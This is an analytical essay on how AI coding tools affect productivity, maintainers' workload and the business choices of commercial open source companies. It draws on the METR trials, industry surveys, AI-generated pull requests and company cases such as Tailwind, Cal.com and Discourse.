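Screen recordings suggest where the time went. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said AI made the work less tiring, so they may have mistaken ease for speed, though Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence either way. If they did, the easier work was still a benefit to them, and a founder could reasonably count it as one too, but it wouldn't get the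 product finished sooner.

The 19% figure comes from work with older tools. Most of the developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic has since replaced several times. The setting was also hard for AI, because the developers already knew their projects very well, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Becker and colleagues thought AI might well speed up work on small new projects, even in early 2025. The developers they studied were more like the core team of an established open source company than a start-up writing its first version.

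### What changed with later tools

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first group, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. This time AI seemed to save time.

| | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

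Both of the later intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group. METR also considers the new data unreliable, because it had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour and a growing number of developers declined to take part rather than do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand.

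A trial can miss most of the benefit if developers leave out a few tasks of that kind. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take 2 hours each without AI and 1.9 hours with it, plus one that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 hours with it. AI cuts her total from 38 hours to 19.1, a saving of 50%. If she keeps the last task out of the trial, the researchers see her total fall from 18 hours to 17.1, a saving of 5%. METR therefore thinks the real speedup was probably larger than its estimates.

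*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis, estimated a 6% speedup from AI across the whole sample and 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save a lot of time. Developers may have had some idea of where AI would help, even if they were poor at judging how much.

Later estimates count output, without random assignment. Epoch AI, a research group, studied the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It found that on a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced work that AI models estimated would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. Anthropic staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, coding agents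 must have more than doubled the total output of Anthropic's researchers, but some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

Engineers at AI companies probably get more out of these tools than most people, so a database company shouldn't expect the same gains. Still, founders who reported higher productivity in the spring of 2026 were probably right that AI had sped up their engineers' coding. The first trial remains a reason to doubt that they could tell by how much. It also shows that people can report a gain when there is none, as its 16 developers did.

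### Productivity, profit and jobs in McKinsey's survey

The McKinsey survey that Malo and colleagues cited on building software in-house also covered productivity, profit and employment. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries between 4 May and 8 June for *The state of AI in 2026*. That period overlaps with the Linux Foundation's survey, so better AI tools can't explain any difference between the two surveys' results. The respondents included at least 654 top executives, such as chief executives and finance chiefs, and 36% worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. McKinsey sells advice on AI, so it gains if readers conclude that companies need help to profit from AI.

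| What respondents judged | Who answered | Share who said yes |
|---|---|---|
| AI's net impact on the company was positive | Founders and leaders in commercial open source | 72% |
| AI improved the respondent's own productivity | McKinsey respondents who use AI in their jobs | 80% |
| AI contributed to the organisation's operating profit | McKinsey respondents | 37% |
| AI contributed to a smaller workforce in the past year | McKinsey respondents at organisations that use AI | 14% |

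The wording of the questions could account for nearly all of the 35-point gap between 72% and 37%. About 1,490 of McKinsey's respondents use AI in their own jobs. If 80% of them became more productive and everyone else is counted as not having done so, that is 69% of the sample, 32 points more than the share who saw an effect on profit. Both figures come from the same survey, so the kind of company can't explain the 32-point difference.

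AI can save employees time without raising profit. An engineer who finishes early may improve the documentation, which raises profit much later, if at all. The company also has to pay for the AI, and a fifth of McKinsey's respondents said that operating costs had limited their organisation's use of it.

The Linux Foundation's question falls somewhere between one about personal gains and one about profit, since it covered the whole company but didn't mention profit. In McKinsey's sample, 37 people saw a profit effect for every 69 who saw a personal gain. If the founders were as generous as people judging their own productivity, the same ratio would reduce 72% to about 39%, almost the same as McKinsey's result. If every founder who answered "positive" meant that AI had raised profits, the comparable figure would be the full 72%. The true figure is probably between these two, but the survey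 isn't detailed enough to narrow the range.

A question about profit is also a poor fit for companies that don't make one. Many start-ups lose money on purpose while they grow, and GitLab, a listed company, still reports an operating loss. Their leaders could truthfully say that AI had helped, yet have no operating profit to attribute to it.

Differences in how many companies use AI explain little of the gap. Nearly nine in ten of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations that use AI regularly. Even if the 37% was calculated from all respondents, including non-users, leaving the non-users out would raise it to only about 42%.

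McKinsey's respondents are far from typical in their use of AI. A US Census Bureau survey, reported by Fortune in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* in December 2026, found that a quarter of US businesses used AI. Among computing and publishing firms, the share was above 60%. This higher figure is the better comparison for companies that sell software, and it makes the founders' 72% look high. If 65% of commercial open source companies used AI, no more than 65% could benefit from using it themselves. Either these companies use AI more than others in their sector, which seems likely, or some of them benefit because their customers use it.

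The difference could also be real, because programmers' salaries are a large part of a software company's costs. McKinsey's results partly support this idea. Respondents most often reported savings from AI in supply chains, service operations and manufacturing, but a small software company does no manufacturing and has little of a supply chain. Software engineering ranked third among the functions where respondents reported higher revenue, after marketing and sales, and product development. If AI helps software companies more than others, it may do so more through new products than through lower costs.

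Two thirds of respondents saw little or no change in jobs from AI, and 14% said it had contributed to a smaller workforce. A year earlier, 32% had expected it to. The same pattern held among the 552 people who answered both surveys, so a change in who took part doesn't explain it. Now 39% expect cuts in the coming year. People evidently overestimated how quickly AI would change their own organisations, and this is another reason to give more weight to what founders report than to what they predict.

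Senior people may also miss some of AI's drawbacks. Among middle managers and staff without management duties, 47% reported at least one strain from using AI, such as mental fatigue or pressure to take on more work, compared with 31% of executives and senior managers. A founder who judges AI from her own experience could therefore be too optimistic about its effect on her engineers.

### The Linux Foundation's study of open source developers

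Founders see even less of what volunteers and other outside contributors do. Sam Boysel and Anni Lai, who also worked on the survey of founders, asked 234 contributors and maintainers about AI for the Linux Foundation's *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (2026). Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts. Red Hat sponsored the study, with support from Futurewei, the Open Source Security Foundation and LF AI & Data.

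Rudra (2026), in *Red Hat Funded a Report*, notes that the Linux Foundation recruited respondents through its newsletters and social media and through partners including Red Hat. Recruitment was therefore similar to that of the founder survey, but this survey's title, *Survey on Generative AI and Open Source Software Development*, mentioned AI, which may have attracted people with strong views on it. In the survey's introduction, the foundation did invite developers who don't use AI to take part.

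Respondents estimated that AI cut the time they spent writing code by 52% on average. The smallest saving, 19%, was in discussing proposed changes. On more complex tasks, 21% said the work took longer with AI. According to Goodtech's *Un quart des pull requests open source sont du « AI slop »*, 66% used the time they saved to clean up old code, 63% to build new features and 58% to learn. Cleaning up code and building features would benefit a company that leads a project.

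These savings are the same kind of estimate that METR's developers got wrong. In the first trial, developers overestimated the time AI saved them by 39 percentage points. An error that large would reduce the 52% saving to 13%, which would still be a benefit. But writing code is only part of a developer's job, so the saving over a whole week is smaller. A developer who spends 12 hours of a 40-hour week writing code would save about six hours, or 16% of the week, if the 52% figure is right, and about an hour and a half if the figure is 13%.

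The answers from maintainers were less cheerful. Many of their complaints concern pull requests, which are changes that people propose to a project's code.

| Maintainers' answers | All projects | Projects with more than 50 contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions have increased | 59% | 69% |
| Estimated share of pull requests that are low-quality "AI slop" | 25% | 31% |

Among maintainers of the larger projects, 64% said reviews now took longer, and burnout was the most common concern at 63%, just ahead of the quality of contributions at 60%. Carter, who leads the foundation's research department, writes in *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* that submissions often look clean at first but lack proper tests or don't fit the project's design. Reviewers have to read such code closely to find its faults.

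The 25% is an average of guesses by 111 people, and nobody counted the pull requests. The definition is also loose. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes these submissions as "low quality or AI-generated", which could include good code written with AI.

Three in four maintainers also use AI to help check contributions. Zorz reports that AI users say it cuts their review time by more than 40%. Maintainers may still complain of longer reviews because an increase in contributions can easily outweigh the time saved on each one. Suppose a maintainer used to review 40 pull requests a month at 30 minutes each, which took 20 hours. If AI cuts each review to 18 minutes but the number of pull requests doubles, she now spends 24 hours.

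Few projects have written rules that limit AI-assisted contributions. Of the 119 people who answered the question, 35% said their project had a policy permitting AI-assisted work, 10% said it had banned such work, and 32% said it had no policy and no plans for one. About a quarter of projects had no way to check AI-assisted contributions.

### Evidence of extra work for maintainers

Project records support part of what maintainers report. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) counted pull requests that maintainers had marked as slop. The number rose from mid-2025 to a peak in May 2026. Projects rarely accepted these pull requests and usually closed them within three days. The fall since May could mean that fewer people are sending slop, or that maintainers have stopped labeling it. Some labels may also be wrong, since maintainers' reasons ranged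 from failed builds to a feeling that the code looked AI-generated.

Only 14% of the people who sent these pull requests disclosed that they had used AI. In the Linux Foundation's study, by contrast, only about one contributor in five said they never disclosed using it, and six in ten said they checked AI-written code line by line and tested it fully. The people who submit low-quality AI-written code are probably not the ones who answer a foundation's survey.

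Most low-quality AI-written code doesn't seem to get into important software. RedMonk, an analyst firm, looked at about 24,000 commits to 15 critical infrastructure projects in the first half of 2026 and could prove AI authorship for less than 1% of the code. The true share is certainly higher, because developers don't have to label AI-written code. *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* (2025) found a similar result for quality. In 151 code repositories where developers acknowledged using AI, there was no general rise in how often they rewrote or deleted code. These results are good for a company's customers, but they depend partly on maintainers reading and rejecting bad submissions.

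Security reports have put similar pressure on projects. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week, whereas some now get hundreds at once. Marty Haught, who works on the Ruby package manager RubyGems, told LeadDev that reviewing a week's reports could now take a full day, up from about 15 minutes.

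At curl, a widely used program for transferring data, the share of useful security reports fell from 15% to 5%, according to Geerling's *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet*. That means reading 20 reports to find a useful one, up from about seven. The lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, stopped paying rewards for reports. But by April 2026, he said the slop had stopped and curl was getting more and more good reports, nearly all made with AI's help. This is much better for curl's users, but it doesn't necessarily reduce Stenberg's workload, because someone has to fix every real flaw.

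### When a company gains and its volunteers lose

Companies employ many maintainers of large projects, so volunteers don't do all of this work. A founder who pays for maintainers' time has reason to count it when she judges AI's net effect. But 60% of maintainers are unpaid, according to the blog Stormy's Corner, and their extra hours don't appear in any company's accounts. The blog also reports that 60% of maintainers have considered quitting.

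Suppose five volunteers maintain the connectors that link Tarnbase's database to other programs. Each works four hours a week, for a total of 20 hours. They used to spend 5 hours reviewing 15 pull requests, at 20 minutes each, and 15 hours on upkeep. AI triples the number of pull requests to 45, so reviews now take 15 hours and leave only 5 for upkeep. Meanwhile, AI saves each of Tarnbase's 20 engineers three hours a week, a total of 60 hours.

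Tarnbase's founder would be right to call AI a net benefit, because the project saves 50 hours a week even after subtracting the 10 hours the volunteers have lost. Tarnbase could use some of that time to help with the reviews. If it doesn't, and all five volunteers quit, its engineers will have to take over 15 hours of upkeep and 15 hours of reviews, which cuts the company's gain to 30 hours.

At a smaller company with five engineers, AI would save 15 hours a week, but replacing the volunteers would take 30. The company would be worse off than before AI, but its founder would have no reason to report this in a survey until the volunteers had left.

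## Companies that AI has helped or hurt, and decisions to open or close code

Some companies have publicly described how AI affected their business, or have given it as their reason for opening or closing their code. Unlike the survey's anonymous answers, these statements have names and dates, so others can check and dispute them.

### Tailwind Labs loses income while its use grows

Tailwind CSS is a free toolkit for styling web pages. Tailwind Labs, the company behind it, made its money by selling ready-made page components and templates, which it advertised in the toolkit's documentation. In early January 2026 it laid off three of its four engineers. PPC Land's *Tailwind CSS lays off 75% of engineering team as AI impacts revenue* reports that only the three co-founders and one engineer remained.

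Tailwind's founder, Adam Wathan, blamed AI. Willison (2026) quotes a GitHub comment in which Wathan said that documentation traffic had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%, although Tailwind was more popular than ever. Wathan wrote that the documentation was the only way people found out about the paid products.

Koren and colleagues' model predicts this loss when agents read the documentation in place of people. But lost visits can explain only part of it. Larkform, the invented company that sold extras for web forms, lost 40% of its visits and 40% of its revenue. Tailwind also lost 40% of its visits, but its revenue fell by 80%. If Tailwind's two falls cover the same period, each remaining visit brought in a third of what it used to (0.2/0.6).

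Visitors may have bought less because an AI agent can write page components for them. Tailwind's pricing could also have contributed. In *Tailwind UI is now Tailwind Plus*, Wathan describes the main paid product as a one-time purchase with lifetime access. Existing customers never have to pay again, so the company needs new ones every year. Sales might have fallen somewhat even without AI, once most interested developers owned a copy.

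One-time pricing also makes revenue fall sooner when a company wins fewer new customers. Suppose one company wins 2,000 customers a year and charges each $300 once. A second has 10,000 subscribers paying $60 a year, and each year it loses a fifth of them and wins 2,000 new ones. Both earn $600,000 a year. Then new customers drop by 80%, to 400 a year for each company.

| Yearly revenue | Before | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
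|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time purchase | $600,000 | $120,000 | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Subscription | $600,000 | $504,000 | $427,000 | $366,000 |

The subscription company also ends up at $120,000 if nothing changes, but it has years to find another source of income. Wathan had to cut staff while his toolkit was still gaining users.

On 8 January, Vercel, Gumroad, Google AI Studio, Lovable and Macroscope publicly committed to sponsoring Tailwind, according to PPC Land's *Tech giants rush to sponsor Tailwind CSS after devastating layoffs* (2026). Google AI Studio and Lovable let people build software with AI, so their sponsorship was a small, voluntary version of the payments that Koren and colleagues want AI platforms to make.

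Eight months later the company stopped trying to grow its business. Nichols (2026) reported in *Tailwind finds “stable, long-term home” with Shopify acquisition* on 9 September that the e-commerce company Shopify was taking over the team. Wathan wrote in *Tailwind Labs is joining Shopify* that developers were by then installing the toolkit more than 110 million times a week. The code keeps its permissive MIT licence and the same people will maintain it. Existing customers keep what they bought, but new customers can no longer buy the paid products.

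Wathan did not mention the fall in revenue in that announcement. He wrote that he had always wanted to develop the toolkit as part of a real product, and that Shopify relies on it heavily. He may have meant it, but he probably would not have closed a healthy business to new customers.

The toolkit's users have lost little so far, because a firm that depends on the code now pays for its upkeep. AI companies have made similar purchases. Bleasel points out that Anthropic bought Bun, a free tool for running JavaScript programs, which had no revenue, and that OpenAI announced a deal for Astral, which makes free tools for Python programmers. Both buyers could have copied the code for free, so he concludes that they were paying for the people who wrote it.

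Tailwind also shows how a survey can miss companies that fail. Wathan was still running an independent company when the Linux Foundation collected responses in the spring of 2026, so he could have reported a negative effect. A 2027 survey would have no independent Tailwind Labs to include.

### Supabase and Cline gain from agents

Tailwind earns nothing when an AI agent adds it to a web page, but an agent that opens a database at Supabase creates an account that Supabase can bill once the application outgrows the free allowance. AI tools already create at least 60% of new Supabase databases, and the company's valuation doubled within eight months.

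An agent could also install Supabase's open source code on the customer's own server, and the customer would pay Supabase nothing. Bleasel cites a report from the technology site XDA that coding agents have made self-hosting "dramatically easier". But he says many agents still choose the hosted service, because somebody has to keep a database running after the agent has set it up. If agents could reliably handle upgrades and night-time failures, more customers might run the free code themselves.

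Cline, an open source coding agent, exists because of AI. Its users had to pay for the AI model that did the work. According to AI Engineer's (2026) account of a talk by Cline's founder, Saoud Rizwan, open code made this expense easier to trust because developers could see what the agent did and where their money went. Rizwan also says Cline was the first to introduce two features, custom rules and a mode in which the agent plans before it acts, and he credits both to conversations with contributors.

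Growing use does not automatically bring Cline income, though, because users can connect their own account with a model provider and pay that provider for the model. AI-generated contributions are now also straining the community that helped shape the product, as they are at other open source projects.

Supabase and Cline both sell something that people need more of when they build software with AI. A company that makes accounting software or a discussion forum can't expect the same increase in demand, even if its engineers use the same tools.

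### Cal.com closes its main code

Cal.com makes scheduling software and was for years a well-known open source alternative to Calendly. In the Linux Foundation's 2025 report, co-founder Bailey Pumfleet told Boysel and colleagues that somebody might always copy a company's code, and that a strong brand mattered in that case. He also said open source had helped sales because customers cared about compliance, privacy and being able to extend the product.

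In *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, Pumfleet (2026) announced on 14 April 2026 that Cal.com was closing its main code after five years, citing security. He argued that an attacker used to need years of experience and a lot of time to find a flaw, whereas AI can now search a public codebase systematically. He compared publishing the code to giving attackers "the blueprints to the vault".

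Pumfleet didn't contradict what he had said in 2025, because a brand can keep customers from leaving for a copy but can't stop an intruder. He did give up some of the sales advantages he had described, since a customer who chose Cal.com so it could inspect the code can no longer inspect the version that holds its data.

Pumfleet had some reason to worry. According to the blog WhyOps, in January 2026 Gecko Security published serious flaws that an AI security tool had found in Cal.com's hosted service. He was less careful with his main example, writing that AI had uncovered a 27-year-old flaw in "the BSD kernel". The Linux news site It's FOSS points out that the flaw was in OpenBSD, one of several BSD systems, and that its developers have since fixed it.

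Cal.com kept a smaller program for hobbyists, Cal.diy, open under the MIT licence. It lacks team scheduling, automated workflows and single sign-on, which lets employees use one company login for many programs. Organisations pay for these features, so leaving them out protects Cal.com's income as well as its security.

Cal.com's production code had already diverged from the public version before the announcement, with major rewrites of how the product handles logins and data. Critics can fairly say that Cal.com was already less open than it looked. But the rewrites also make closing the code a more useful defence, because the old public code, which anyone may have saved, no longer matches the most important parts of the product.

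### Whether closed code is safer

Discourse (2026), which makes forum software for more than 22,000 communities, replied within days that it would keep its code open. It agreed that AI had made flaws much faster to find, but argued that attackers can study a web service from the outside without its source code, while closing the code stops friendly researchers from inspecting it. FOSS Force called Cal.com's decision "security through obscurity", the much criticised practice of relying on secrecy for protection.

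Discourse's latest monthly release fixed 50 security problems that the company had found with AI. Before a person looked at a suspected flaw, an agent had to prove it was real by running a test on a private copy of the product. The agent proposed a repair at the same time. This is close to what the Open Source Security Foundation recommends in a guide that, according to Slashdot, warns against trusting any AI-written repair without automated tests and human review.

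However, Discourse's own team ran those scans, and a closed company can scan its own code the same way. The 50 fixes are good evidence that AI helps defenders, but they don't show that defenders need open code. To show that, Discourse would have to report how many flaws outsiders found that its staff had missed. It says hundreds of outside developers have contributed security patches over the years, but not what share of all its security patches came from them.

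A made-up example shows why that share matters. Suppose a product has 100 undiscovered flaws, and the company's own scans find 70 of them whether the code is open or closed. If the code is open, friendly outsiders find another 15, and attackers find 40% of the remaining 15, or 6 flaws. If the code is closed, 30 flaws remain after the company's scans, and attackers would also find 6 if they found 20% of them. Closing the code therefore makes this product safer only if it cuts the attackers' success rate by more than half.

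Cal.com and Discourse disagree about both numbers in that calculation. Pumfleet thinks secrecy makes an attack much harder, while Discourse thinks it makes little difference but drives away a lot of help. Neither company has published a measurement. The answer could also be different for each company, because Discourse has had 13 years to attract outside researchers and a younger project may have hardly any.

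There is better evidence that outsiders can find flaws in large numbers. OpenUK's *Security and Vendor response* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that its tools found 6,202 serious flaws in more than 1,000 open source projects. Anthropic didn't need the owners' permission to read that code. A company with closed code gets this kind of help only if it gives outsiders its code or obtains the tools itself.

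Access to the tools is another difficulty. Anthropic had limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations, and Pumfleet worried on a conference panel that somebody would release an equally capable model for anyone to download. The other panellist, Avery Pennarun, who runs the network security company Tailscale, posted the transcript, *Web Summit Vancouver 2026* (apenwarr, 2026), on his blog. Pennarun replied that the restriction was a gift because it gave defenders time to repair important software before attackers had anything as good. Pumfleet complained that without access to the model, he had no good way to defend his own product against it.

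Pennarun was also more hopeful about the long run. Most software has never had a security review, he said, and AI can check every change as developers make it. If companies use it that way, they should eventually have few old flaws left to fix. He expected the makers of critical software to pay heavily for the best protection, and advised small teams to keep their home-made tools off the public internet.

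Pumfleet also complained that different AI scanners find different flaws, so he had no reliable way to tell whether Cal.com was secure. Discourse's testing step solves part of this problem by removing false alarms, but no scan can prove that no flaws remain, whether the code is open or closed.

Cost is becoming less of an obstacle. Discourse estimated that a full scan would cost $2,000 at retail prices but about $50 through a subscription that the AI company subsidises. The year before, Discourse had spent tens of thousands of dollars on outside security reviews that it considered worse. At retail prices, monthly scans would cost $24,000 a year, which a company with Cal.com's roughly $30 million in funding could afford.

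Discourse suspected that companies like Cal.com really close their code for business reasons, such as rivals who copy it, communities that object to decisions, and investors who ask why the company gives its product away. It offered no evidence about Cal.com's discussions. Pumfleet has said he hopes to reopen the code when the security situation improves. If scanning becomes cheap and reliable and Cal.com's code is still closed in a few years, Discourse's suspicion will seem more plausible.

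### Warp opens its client

On 28 April, two weeks after Cal.com closed its code, Warp (2026) announced that it was opening the code of its main product under the AGPL licence. The product is a program in which developers type commands and direct AI agents, and the company has nearly a million active users.

Warp's founder had considered opening its code since launching the product about five years earlier. Lloyd writes in *Warp is now open-source* that the company debated the move every year and that agents persuaded it for the first time in 2026. Writing code no longer limited Warp, but people still had to decide what to build and check that it worked, and Warp's own staff could do only so much of that. Lloyd wants outsiders to help with both while agents write most of the code.

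His reasoning fits Demirer and colleagues' finding that faster coding leads to few extra releases unless people also do more of the work around it. It also fits Warp's experience, since OpenAI reports that agents help create about 90% of its proposed code changes. Lloyd was also open about his commercial motives, because Warp competes with richer closed-source companies and can't afford to undercut their prices.

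The arrangement also promotes Oz, Warp's service for managing agents. Contributors may use any coding agent, but Warp prefers that they use Oz. OpenAI sponsors the project and supplies the models used for the work. FOSS Force noted that OpenAI, despite its name, is a proprietary company.

Inviting outside contributions is risky now. Bleasel says a growing number of maintainers keep their code open but no longer accept any outside changes to it. Lloyd is betting that Warp's agents can sort and check what strangers send. If they can't, his staff will have more of the work that was already slowing them down.

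Warp is a clear example of opening code, which the Linux Foundation found to be nearly twice as common as closing it. But Warp is unusual because it sells tools for managing agents, and an open project full of agents is a good demonstration of those tools. A database company that opened a paid feature would not get the same publicity.

### Rebuilding open source products with AI

The best-known AI rebuild of a commercial open source product is vinext, Cloudflare's version of Next.js. Vercel gives Next.js away and makes money by hosting sites built with it. Cloudflare also sells hosting, and now recommends vinext as the default way to run Next.js sites on its platform.

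Next.js has the permissive MIT licence, so there was no licensing dispute. Malte Ubl of Vercel pointed out that Cloudflare could have copied the code at any time. Rebuilding the framework for another company's servers used to take far more work than copying it, but AI made it much easier. Cloudflare's early version had security flaws, but the company has since released version 1.0.

Cloudflare still depends on Vercel's engineers. Cloudflare's agents check the early test versions of Next.js every day and reproduce the changes, so Vercel pays to design new features and Cloudflare gets them soon afterwards. Elastic had a similar complaint about Amazon, but it could at least stop Amazon from using Elastic's new code by changing the licence.

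Whether Vercel could do the same depends on a question raised by the dispute over chardet, a library whose maintainer rewrote it with Claude and changed its licence from the LGPL to the MIT licence. The LGPL is less restrictive than the GPL. It lets closed programs use a library but requires anyone who distributes a changed version to share the changes.

The original author, Mark Pilgrim, reasonably objected that this was not a clean-room rewrite, in which one group describes the program and another writes a new one from the description alone. The maintainer knew the old code well, and Claude may have seen it in training.

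The opposing argument is that copyright protects how a program is written but leaves others free to write one that does the same job. A clean room is a way to prove that nobody copied, but a rewrite without one can still be original. Richard Fontana, a lawyer, saw no basis for keeping the old licence, and Heather Meeker, another lawyer in the field, thought he was probably right.

If Fontana is right, a company can no longer count on cutting off a rival by changing its licence, because the rival's agents can study each new version and write their own version. If a court sided with Pilgrim, companies would keep some of that protection, though they would have to prove that an agent had relied on their code. Bleasel advises companies whose licence is the main thing stopping a competitor not to expect the protection to last much longer.

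Chardet is weak evidence of commercial harm because its own maintainer rewrote it and no company lost sales. Vinext involves two companies that compete for the same customers, but they have no legal dispute. A court case over a rival's use of AI to rebuild the paid features of a copyleft product would provide evidence on both commercial harm and the legal question.

### How often, and why the bad news travels

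Tailwind's revenue fell while its use grew. This one case is enough to justify the fear that AI can reduce a company's revenue even as use of its product grows, so Aniszczyk's statement that AI "isn't a threat" to commercial open source is too broad. Supabase shows that agents can also bring in accounts that a company can charge for. Together, the two cases suggest that a founder should first check whether the company can earn money from an agent that uses its product.

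Collecting cases like these can't show how many companies are in Tailwind's position and how many are in Supabase's. Cal.com and Warp made opposite decisions two weeks apart, and a reader who saw only one of those stories would have formed a confident but misleading idea of the trend.

Bad news is also more likely to be noticed. A layoff happens on a particular day, and even a small one can sound dramatic as a percentage. The "75% of the engineering team" that Tailwind laid off was three people. When engineers each save a few hours a week, reporters have no event to cover. The company has no reason to announce the savings and may prefer that competitors don't know.

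In a group of 1,000 companies with the survey's proportions, AI would have helped 720 and hurt 80. If journalists wrote about one in four of the companies it hurt and one in 100 of those it helped, readers would see 20 stories of harm and about 7 of benefit. They would conclude that harm was nearly three times as common as benefit, although AI had helped nine times as many companies as it hurt.

Reversals get attention for a similar reason. Cal.com had said for five years that it believed in open source, so its decision to close its code was news. Discourse, like most companies in the survey, changed nothing, and it wrote about its decision only because Cal.com had closed its code. In February the drawing software company tldraw attracted attention just by suggesting that it might hide its tests from AI agents. Its founder, Steve Ruiz, later said the suggestion was mostly a joke, and the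 tests stayed public.

Good news gets published when a company raises money, as Supabase's did, but those stories are about companies that investors value in the billions. A survey is probably the only place where a self-funded company of six people that had a slightly better year because of AI would appear.
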